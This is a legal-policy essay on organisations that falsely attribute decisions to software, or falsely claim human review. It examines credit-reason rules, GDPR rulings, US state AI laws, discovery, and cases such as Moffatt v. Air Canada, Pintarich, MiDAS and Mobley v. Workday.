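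The most serious case involves Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete online purchases for its users with AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, saying he had raised more than $40 million by misrepresenting the technology. They alleged that the app's automation rate, the share of purchases that software completed without a person, was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors in a call center in the Philippines were making the purchases by hand. Prosecutors say that when a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate opened another call center in Romania to deal with the backlog, and Saniger had investors' own purchases moved to the front of the queue so that they wouldn't become suspicious. A local storm would not normally delay purchases made by software, so the backlog was a sign that people were making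 them.

An automation rate depends on what counts as human help. The 400-person firm's agent completes 5,000 of 8,000 invoices, a rate of 62.5%. If a clerk checks and approves all 5,000, the rate is zero under the strictest definition, though the agent still saves a lot of work. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Nate's case because prosecutors say people did the whole job. Presto's customers would have needed to know how often staff corrected an order and how often they took it themselves.

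The same measure would work for job cuts, but the law gives dismissed workers less use of it. A company that tells investors "AI handles 60% of our invoices" has made a factual claim that its records can disprove, while a statement that AI "will transform" the department is a forecast, which American securities law protects considerably when it comes with adequate warnings. That law also protects people who trade in the company's shares. If the directors of the 400-person firm falsely announced that AI had replaced the ten clerks, an investor who bought shares because of the announcement might be able to sue, but the clerks could not sue under that law unless they too had bought or sold shares.

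## Laws that require reasons and records

The dismissed clerks may have no claim under securities law, but other laws make organizations explain their decisions or keep records of them. Legislators wrote most of these laws to prevent discrimination or protect personal data, not to catch employers who falsely blame software. It is still worth checking whether they would expose the directors of the 400-person firm if the directors had written their list by hand and said the software had chosen.

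### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to a specific statement of the principal reasons. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Saying only that software made the decision would therefore be inadequate, even if it were true.

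The official commentary on Regulation B also covers decisions made partly by software and partly by people. If a scoring model rejects an application, the reasons the lender gives must come from the factors the model scored. If the application passes and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must be the ones the officer considered, even if the model scored the same factors. Suppose a bank's cutoff is 620 and an applicant scores 640, but a loan officer refuses her because she has changed jobs twice this year. The bank writes to her that her credit history is too short. Her short history did lower her score, but the letter breaks the rule because the officer refused her for changing jobs.

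Few rules in American law come this close to prohibiting false attribution. Applicants can sue, and the lender must keep the application and the information it used for 25 months, so the 640 should be on file. But an applicant has no reason to sue unless she suspects the letter is false, and she can't tell that from reading it.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* told lenders that they couldn't excuse missing reasons by saying their algorithms were too complicated to understand. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The bureau's notice said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of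 Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The circular only interpreted Regulation B, which remains in force, so a lender that can't say why its model refused someone is still breaking the rule, though the bureau is now less likely to pursue it.

### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers employers as well as lenders. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with their explicit consent. Article 15 lets people see the data an organization holds about them and, at least where Article 22 applies, get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

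Under these articles, a European firm takes a risk if the dismissal letter says that software alone chose the forty. The directors would be admitting to something that is usually unlawful, and each of the forty could demand to know how the software worked. A firm that really did leave the choice to software therefore has a reason to claim that a manager decided.

Two companies can also divide a decision so that neither seems to have made it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA only outlined its method, called the rest a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. But the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that calculating a score is itself an automated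 decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The duty to explain then falls on the company that calculated the score. The ruling doesn't help an applicant find out whether the bank relied on the score or merely cited it.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, *SCHUFA* didn't settle how much a company has to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When pressed to explain, Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and said it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to the judgment, that score showed very good credit, while the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy. The company seems to have explained a different calculation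 from the one used to refuse her.

The Viennese court in CK's case recognized that a right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give a wrong one. It appointed an expert, who wanted CK to receive her data, the formula and her value for each factor. The expert also wanted her to see the scores the same formula had produced for other people over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation herself.

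In February 2025 the EU court ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a form the person can understand. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, but telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its two results differed. A firm that wrote its list by hand has no automated procedure to describe, so inventing one would mean giving a false answer to a legal request. But the judges didn't adopt the expert's list, and they left most of the checking to courts and regulators.

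People can do some checking themselves by comparing their explanations. Suppose the 400-person firm dismissed everyone who scored below 65, and told Asha, who scored 62, that 15 more points for attendance would have saved her. Each attendance point must then be worth

(65 − 62) ÷ 15 = 0.2

which matches the formula. If the firm told a colleague who scored 63 that four more attendance points would have been enough, each point would be worth

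(65 − 63) ÷ 4 = 0.5

One weighted sum can't produce both answers, so at least one of the explanations is wrong.

Asha could also ask for her score, whether or not the decision was fully automated. The judges treated a credit profile as personal data that its subject can obtain, and the same should apply to a performance score. If the firm replies that it has no score for her, the letter is almost certainly false. If it sends one, she needs to know when the firm calculated it.

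### How long organizations must keep records

| Rule | What they must keep | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months |
| US federal anti-discrimination rules | Personnel records | 1 year, or until a discrimination charge is resolved |
| Regulation B | Credit applications and the information used | 25 months |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Records needed to show compliance | 3 years |
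| California's employment rules | Data used in or produced by automated systems | 4 years |

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, such as software for dismissing staff and scoring borrowers. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them. This right covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, unlike the GDPR's right to information about the logic.

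These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has amended the timetable. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments took effect on July 27. The rules for systems in the Act's Annex III, which matter most here, now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the deadlines for some other high-risk systems move to 2028. The right to an explanation probably does not apply yet either. Although it is in a different chapter from the delayed rules, it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules defining that category are among those delayed.

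Once the logging rules apply, a European firm that says a high-risk system selected its staff should be able to produce logs. If it has none within the six-month retention period, either it broke the law or the system never ran. But a firm that dismissed people on April 1 could delete the logs on October 1, perhaps before anyone had hired a lawyer. For most systems, the Act also doesn't list what each log entry must contain, so a log might show that the software ran but omit Asha's score.

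California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, are more useful. They cover tools that help people decide as well as tools that decide alone, and they require employers to keep the data for four years. On a natural reading, that data includes the output of every run, so directors who reran the software until they liked the names would have to keep the lists they rejected. It also includes data used to customize a tool for an employer, which could show that someone had retrained it on a different target.

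Separate privacy rules in California take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that larger companies must describe an automated system before they use it, including whether its output is the only factor in a decision and what the human's role is. If the directors told staff in March that managers would make the final choice, they couldn't easily write in May that the software had made it. The rules apply only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making, but a reviewer counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, analyze it and change the decision, so a manager who clicked "approve" forty times without looking would not count.

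### Colorado's notices

Colorado's new law takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on May 14, 2026, and that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The new law replaces a 2024 law that never took effect.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) places duties on organizations when an automated output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. This means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If the decision goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language and explain how to find out its name, version and developer.

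The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft, would require this description to be accurate and to cover the role of any human reviewers. Its sample notices distinguish a decision for which software was "the sole basis" from one that employees reviewed. An organization that can't explain how its system influenced a decision would break the law.

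A revised draft in October added a presumption that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. The organization could rebut this presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, for example that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026) describes and criticizes the presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

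Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. Crenshaw is right about the evidence, but a presumption only determines who has to produce it, and the organization has the records. A reviewer who worked independently should have left some notes, and an organization that expects to need such notes can tell its reviewers to write them.

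This presumption would help against organizations that claim a person made a decision that software made, but it could also help the directors of the 400-person firm. Suppose they wrote their list first and then adjusted the software until it produced the same names. Because they reviewed the output and it matches their decision, the state would presume that the software influenced a choice it had nothing to do with. Under the draft, only the organization is expected to rebut the presumption, and this organization wants people to believe it.

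If the firm never ran any software, the law's notice duties may not apply, because they cover only organizations that use such a system. Still, a false notice would be harder to write than the firm's vague letter, because the employees could ask for the software's name, version and developer. The developer must keep version identifiers and change logs for three years, and those might show that the version named in the notice was released after the dismissals.

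Enforcement is the law's main weakness. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 most violators will get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one employee. Dismissed staff can't sue under this law, but they keep their rights under other laws and could use the notice as evidence in those lawsuits. If the employer wrote in the notice that software was the sole basis for the decision and a manager later testifies to having chosen the names, the staff can show that the employer changed its explanation.

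### Platforms that must name a human

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as ride-hailing apps, gives workers rights when an automated system makes or supports a decision. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker must get written reasons and can request a review. A platform that blamed software for closing an account would be admitting a breach, so it would gain nothing by doing so falsely. It could still be tempted to claim a human review that never really happened.

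EU countries have until December 2, 2026, to put the Platform Work Directive into national law, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*. Germany was still drafting its version in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Until a country passes its own law, workers there will usually find it hard to rely on the directive against a private platform.

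### Getting records through a lawsuit

In American lawsuits, each side can use a process called discovery to demand relevant material from the other, including prompts and chat histories, within limits set by what the case is worth. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with users' identities removed. In the humanities grants case, the official record left out ChatGPT until the judge ordered a wider search.

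Companies often resist disclosure by saying that their software is a trade secret. A judge can respond with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The order might let the other side's lawyers and experts examine a formula but not show it to their client. Defendants don't always get even this limited access. Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant whose judge referred to a COMPAS score, never learned how the tool had weighed his answers, because its maker considered that a trade secret.

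Lawyers may not need the secret formula, though, to find out whether the software chose anyone. If the question is whether the 400-person firm ran it before the directors had a list, lawyers need the date of each run and the names it produced, not the weights. Asking for the dates first would avoid an argument about the formula, since the firm could hardly claim that they are proprietary. Proving masking, however, means comparing versions of the formula, which makes a protective order worth the trouble.

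Under the federal rules, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it can foresee a lawsuit. If it doesn't, and records are lost that nobody can recover elsewhere, the judge can order measures to repair any harm to the other side. An adverse inference also requires proof of intent, which was missing in the grants case.

Suppose a firm's chatbot deletes conversations after 90 days. The directors used it on April 1, and a lawyer for the dismissed staff wrote to them on May 15. If the firm carelessly left automatic deletion on, the prompts were lost around the end of June, and the staff might get permission to tell the jury about the loss. If the personnel director deleted the prompts by hand on May 16, the judge could let the jury presume that they would have hurt the firm's case. Retention laws help because they require firms to keep records before anyone foresees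 a lawsuit. A California firm that deleted its data after 90 days would already have broken the four-year rule, though that wouldn't prove it meant to hide anything.

### When someone is hurt by a product

Most European countries have nothing as broad as American discovery. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives people harmed by defective products a limited version of it. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant who shows that their claim is plausible can get a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

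This goes further than an American adverse inference because the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hide the evidence. The directive would be most useful when a manufacturer blames a person for what its machine did. If a carmaker said a driver had caused a crash while its software was steering, it would have to produce the driving logs or face the presumption. If a hospital falsely blamed diagnostic software for a doctor's mistake, the software's maker would have a strong reason to disclose logs showing that the software wasn't at fault.

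The forty dismissed employees could rarely use the directive. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job by itself. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, so an employee who became ill might sue, but the defendant would usually be the company that made the software, not the firm that claimed to have used it.

### Rules that begin with an admission

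Most of these laws take effect when an organization uses a system, and they leave the organization to say whether it did. That makes sense if the worry is hidden automation. Reformers have mostly pushed in the same direction. In October, EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer organizations to urge Colorado to strengthen its draft. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed by a graduate student, proposes records of what human reviewers considered. Such records would do a lot to expose nominal human review. They could also catch a false attribution by accident, if the notes showed managers discussing names before the software had run.

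Few of these laws provide a way to check a claim that software was used. New York's layoff form, for example, relies on the employer's own answer about automation. A rule aimed at false attribution would require any organization that told someone software had made a decision about them to supply, on request, the output, its date and the version of the software that produced it. An honest organization could do this in minutes. The GDPR's right of access already comes close, though it doesn't clearly entitle Asha to the date of her score.

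### Cost and secrecy

Business groups say laws like Colorado's cost too much. Crenshaw objects that the state never estimated the cost of compliance and wants at least a year to prepare after the final rules appear. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, argues that uncertainty about the law's reach could discourage innovation. It also notes that Colorado's threshold for covering a system is much lower than California's.

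Keeping the decision record itself is cheap. If each of the firm's 400 appraisals is 1,000 words long, at about six bytes a word, they take up

400 × 1,000 × 6 = 2.4 million bytes

or roughly as much as one photograph. Saving all of them again for each of twenty runs would take 48 million bytes. Some other duties are much more expensive. Colorado's draft would make organizations name every source of a person's data, including the sources that their data brokers used, and Crenshaw says that this may be impossible for companies handling large volumes. That information may help someone correct an error in their file, but it says little about whether software or a person made the decision. Colorado could relax that duty without making false attributions any harder to detect.

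The secrecy objection is stronger. Crenshaw argues that people could reverse-engineer a model from the scores it gives them, as three employees could with the 400-person firm's formula. Future staff might then focus on the measured targets and neglect the rest of their work. A lender could lose more, because fraudsters could use the same method.

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Under Colorado's law, the organization makes the first decision and can withhold anything it considers a trade secret if it tells the person it has done so. The directors who never ran the software could send Asha that notice, and unless the attorney general investigated,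 she could not know that there was no secret to protect.

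## Who answers when AI is the excuse

The directors of the 400-person firm would invent a trade secret only if blaming the software benefited them, and how much it does depends largely on the law. An organization gains by saying that software decided if courts treat a machine's error more leniently than a person's bad motive. But if automated decisions carry extra duties, as they do under Europe's data protection rules, it gains by saying that a person decided. Montgomery describes institutions as choosing whichever account makes the decision seem outside their control, and sometimes giving the regulator one account and the rejected applicant the other.

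### What the lie is worth

Suppose the directors picked the forty names themselves, to punish people who had complained about unpaid overtime. If they admit it, they expect to pay $600,000. If everyone believes that the software chose, they expect to pay $200,000, for claims that don't depend on motive. Say the dismissed staff have a one-in-five chance of exposing the lie, in which case the firm pays the full $600,000. On average, lying costs

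0.8 × $200,000 + 0.2 × $600,000 = $280,000

so it saves the firm $320,000. The worst that can happen is that the firm pays what it owed anyway. An extra penalty for lying would have to reach $1.6 million to cancel the gain, because the firm would pay it only one time in five.

Krystosek's rule would remove the gain more directly by holding a firm responsible for its algorithm as it would be for a person. The rule works well for claims in which motive doesn't matter. An airline passenger who gets wrong information is just as badly off whether it came from a clerk or a chatbot, so a court can treat the two cases alike.

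The rule is harder to apply to retaliation. If software really did choose the forty and nobody tampered with it, nobody was punishing the complainers. Making that firm pay $600,000 would punish it for a motive it didn't have. But as long as an honest firm pays less, a dishonest one will have a reason to blame software falsely. Laws about motive will always leave some of that incentive, so courts can only make the lie easier to catch or more expensive.

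Equal liability also doesn't affect what the public or investors think, so a firm could have reason to blame software even if it gained nothing in court.

### California bars one excuse

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed a person from arguing in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and others' share of the blame (comparative fault).

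If a firm's AI agent emails an employee's medical file to the whole staff and she sues for negligence, the firm can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can argue that the vendor was 70% to blame for selling an agent that ignored access limits, but it can't ask the jury to assign that 70% to the agent itself, because the law covers the fault of another "person or entity", and software is neither.

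Defendants may not lose much from the ban, because the argument hadn't been working. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no examples of anyone using it successfully, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) called it theoretical and unlikely to succeed. The bill's co-sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, compared AI companies to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't blame the dog. Its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), argued that settling the point early would prevent years of motions and appeals.

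The law's final wording makes that less likely. An early version had no clause protecting other evidence, and the Assembly committee quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that it would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law as passed expressly protects all three, and the Children's Advocacy Institute wrote that Senate amendments had ended the opposition.

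A company barred from arguing that "the agent acted on its own" can therefore still argue that "nobody could have predicted what it would do", which is close to Matthias's argument about the elevator. The injured person is still somewhat better off, because an argument about foreseeability leads to questions about what the company tested and who was watching the agent. A court that accepted the barred argument might never have asked those questions.

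The law does much less for someone who has to prove a motive. The Senate Judiciary Committee stressed that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims. If a woman who signed the overtime complaint sues for retaliation, the law leaves the directors free to deny that they meant to punish her. They can reply that the software picked her and that they never looked at who signed. If she alleges that they wrote the list by hand, the law may not apply at all, because it covers AI that allegedly caused harm, and she would be arguing that the software didn't cause hers. The firm's formula, with its three fixed weights, probably isn't AI under the law's definition, which requires a system to infer from its input how to generate its output.

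Connecticut has a similar rule for employers. Under the new provision, quoted by the employment law firm Ogletree, using an automated tool is "not a defense against a complaint alleging a discriminatory practice". King and Ray, in *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment*, explain that the provision applies from October 1, 2026, and that courts may consider how well and how recently the employer tested its tool for bias and what it did about the results. Here too, the worker must prove discrimination.

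### Air Canada's chatbot

Both California committees cited *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known case of a company blaming its chatbot. In 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could pay full fare and apply for the bereavement discount afterward. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before he flew. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him C$812.02 in damages and fees.

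Air Canada's often-reported claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions is partly the tribunal's paraphrase of a vaguer argument. According to the ruling, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission".

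The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. McMahon reasoned similarly when she refused to let the US government blame ChatGPT for its labels on humanities grants. But Moffatt's case was easier than most. Air Canada's attribution was true, since the chatbot had given the wrong advice, and Moffatt only had to show that the airline had carelessly misled him, so the tribunal never had to ask what anybody at Air Canada intended.

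### A letter that nobody decided to send

An Australian court had earlier let a government agency disown a letter its computer produced. The taxpayer in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) owed a large debt and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 the office wrote that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid, but the office later said he still owed interest and the letter was a mistake. An officer had typed details into a system that generated letters from a template, and hadn't read the letter before it went out.

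Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so the letter the taxpayer received was not a decision. The majority considered the facts unusual and didn't expect the ruling to cause much uncertainty.

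Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision must change because technology now lets part or all of an agency's decision-making happen without human thought. He thought it unfair for an agency to send someone what looked like a decision and later disown it by pointing to what its officer had privately concluded.

The majority reasonably worried that a clerical slip shouldn't necessarily cost the public a large sum. But their test rewards an officer for not reading the letter, because the office would have been bound if the officer had read it and agreed with it. The test also works badly for fully automated systems. If nobody thinks about a case before the computer refuses a benefit, an agency could argue that it has made no decision, and the person may have nothing to challenge. The judges didn't have to settle that, because this software did little more than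 fill in a template. Australia's High Court declined to hear an appeal.

### Michigan's fraud software

In Michigan, the lack of a human decision was part of the complaint. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. When the program found a mismatch between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that they no longer checked. If they didn't reply within ten days, the program could find them guilty of fraud. The agency could then demand up to four times the disputed amount and collect it by seizing wages and tax refunds. Fraud requires intent, so the program in effect treated silence as evidence of intent. The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement and concluded that about 93% of the cases weren't fraud.

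Some of the people the system had accused sued agency officials and the contractors who had worked on it. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let the main claim against them proceed, because people have a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before the state takes their benefits. The ruling came before any trial and didn't find anyone liable.

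The case suggests a way around the difficulty in *Pintarich*. The Michigan claimants sued the people they held responsible for putting the system in place and running it. They didn't have to find the person who had decided their individual cases, because no one had. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

### Workday and its customers

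When an employer buys software from a vendor, each can say the other made the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use hiring software from Workday, and every one rejected him. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday instead of the employers for discrimination. Workday replied that it only supplies software.

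Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the plaintiff proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and earlier courts had applied this to outside companies that took over tasks such as hiring. Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know about it. Lin observed that, without liability for agents, it appeared nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

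She also refused to treat software differently from a human delegate. In an earlier case, a court held an outside company liable for calculating retirement benefits in a way that paid women less. She wrote that under Workday's argument, the company could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

This theory covers software that takes part in the decision, not software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products modestly in court. Workday told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions", while Mobley's complaint quotes the company's website as saying that its software can cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Rejections in the middle of the night support Mobley's account only weakly, because a simple rule written by an employer,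 such as "reject anyone without a license", would work just as fast.

Lin's example involved deliberate bias, but Mobley's surviving federal claims are for disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held that Workday is directly responsible for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

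Workday is now trying to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two November 10 filings. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes that it says could include millions of people. In the other, it asks Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. Members must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

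Workday also argues that a court would have to examine every job separately, because each customer turns on and sets up the features and its own recruiters choose whom to reject. This is a serious argument, since an employer that lets the software reject people automatically has handed over more of the decision than one that uses it to sort a list.

Workday also says, less convincingly, that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But people who join a lawsuit over rejection will mostly have been rejected everywhere. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews at the two sets of employers.

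The applicants may not have the data for that. Workday says the applicants' expert didn't analyze age because the records they obtained don't include it. In May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday needn't hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to get the data from them on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday. The companies disagreed about who held the records as well as about who made the decisions.

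### Making a false excuse cost more

Ajunwa (2020), in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, proposes a new legal doctrine called discrimination per se. It draws on cases such as one in Minnesota in 1889, in which a drugstore clerk sold poison without the warning label that state law required, and the customer drank it and died. The court held that breaking a safety law of that kind was enough to establish liability. Under Ajunwa's proposal, legislators would first require employers to audit their hiring software. If an employer then willfully failed to audit and correct it, a court could treat the failure as initial evidence that the employer meant to discriminate. To win, the employer would then have to show that its practice was not discriminatory.

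She considers the objection that nobody could say when the doctrine applied, and replies that courts have to work this out for every new doctrine. She also responds to the objection that audits would burden employers, arguing that automated hiring saves them money and that they already have to supervise human staff.

Neither reply addresses the largest difficulty, the step from neglect to intent. In the poison case, breaking the law established negligence. An employer that skips an audit may also be merely negligent, and Páez's proposal to treat biased software as negligence fits that evidence better. Ajunwa's rule would still help against false attribution, because directors who blamed software they had never run would also have to produce an audit of it. But an audit for race or sex bias wouldn't reveal that directors had rerun a model until it ranked the employees who had complained about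 overtime at the bottom.

Courts would also need access to the audits. In the Workday case, the magistrate judge let the company keep its bias tests secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She ruled that Workday hadn't waived privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet. A company can therefore advertise that it tests for bias without showing anyone the results. Connecticut's rule should make this less tempting, since an employer that wants credit for its tests will presumably have to produce them.

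Courts could also require anyone who blames a system to produce the decision record. If an employer said "the software chose her" but did not produce the record, the court would treat the decision as made by people. The employer would lose its excuse but not necessarily the case. *Burdine* currently requires much less. The requirement should apply even if another company stores the data, because otherwise employers and vendors could keep sending people to each other. Courts could likewise require an organization that claims human judgment to show what the reviewer looked at.

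Another of Ajunwa's ideas would give applicants some of these records without a lawsuit. American law lets people see the files that credit reporting agencies keep on them. She argues that many hiring platforms fit the legal definition of such an agency, because they assemble and evaluate information about people and pass it to employers. A platform couldn't avoid the law just by saying it isn't a reporting agency. In 2013, regulators told a company that sold criminal record checks through an app that its disclaimer saying so wasn't enough.

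Better records would make lying much less attractive. If the dismissed staff could expose a false letter four times out of five, the average cost of the lie would be

0.2 × $200,000 + 0.8 × $600,000 = $520,000

The directors would still save $80,000, but a $100,000 penalty would cancel that saving. When they were caught one time in five, the penalty had to be $1.6 million.

Legislators could make it an offense in itself to lie to someone about who or what decided their case. At $2,500 per false letter, a firm that sent forty would owe $100,000. Under *Hicks*, an employee who proves only that the employer lied can still lose a discrimination case. California's general law on deceit covers people who trick someone into changing their position, but a dismissed employee usually doesn't act on a false letter. A separate penalty would also cover directors who dismiss people they find annoying and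 blame the software, a situation pretext law rarely reaches.

A penalty for falsely blaming an automated system would have to be limited to statements that the organization knew were false. Otherwise it would penalize a personnel director who sincerely repeats a vendor's wrong description of its product. It should apply equally to a firm that falsely claims a person reviewed an automated decision, since penalizing only one of these lies would encourage the other.

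Employers might respond by saying less. Most private employers in the United States don't have to explain a dismissal, and a letter that says only "we have eliminated your position" contains no claim about software that could be false. Employees who want reasons would lose out, but a firm that gives none can't benefit from blaming a machine. Regulation B avoids this problem for credit because lenders can't withhold their reasons.

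### Junior staff, small firms and honest reliance

Rules that always require finding a human behind the software could lead to punishing the wrong one. If the firm can't blame its scoring system, it may blame the personnel officer who clicked "approve" forty times, which would put her in a moral crumple zone. American discrimination law limits this risk in court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993) that individual supervisors aren't liable under Title VII, reasoning that an employer that has to pay will quickly correct the supervisor. Suits over constitutional rights are riskier for staff because the main federal statute doesn't let people sue a state for damages, so claimants like those in Michigan sue individual officials.

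The employer can still discipline or fire the officer, whatever the court does. A penalty for false attribution should therefore fall on the organization, and on an individual only if that person knew the statement was false and had the authority to correct it. A firm that names a reviewer should also have to show that she had the time and power to say no, because naming a reviewer who had neither is another false attribution.

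Small firms might struggle to keep the records, though the files are tiny and the burden would apply only to firms that blame software. Legislators could also exempt the smallest employers, as Title VII does by covering only those with at least fifteen employees. The harder problem is information that only the vendor has, such as which version of the software was running. King and Ray point out that Connecticut makes developers give employers enough information to comply with its law but doesn't list any records that developers must create. An honest shop could then lose a true excuse because its vendor had kept no logs. A court could let the shop meet its burden by showing that it had asked the vendor for the records in good time, and draw any conclusion about the missing logs against the vendor.

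The objection about honest reliance deserves the most weight. A firm that picks a well-tested tool, checks it and follows it in good faith has arguably behaved better than one that lets managers rely on instinct. If the firm faces the same liability as a careless one, it may drop the tool. Ajunwa cites Stephanie Bornstein's argument that an employer may be reckless if it knows bias could affect its decisions but does nothing to prevent it, even though tools such as algorithms are cheap and available. An employer could then face claims both for using such software and for not using it.

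When motive matters, the honest belief rule in current law protects honest reliance fairly well. A burden to produce records wouldn't change that, since an honest firm would usually have them. Where motive doesn't matter, California's foreseeability clause and Connecticut's attention to testing let firms show that they were careful. Protecting the employer completely is fair only if somebody else can be held responsible. In Lin's example of the rigged tool, the employer was innocent and the vendor was guilty, so excusing the employer is reasonable as long as applicants can sue the vendor.

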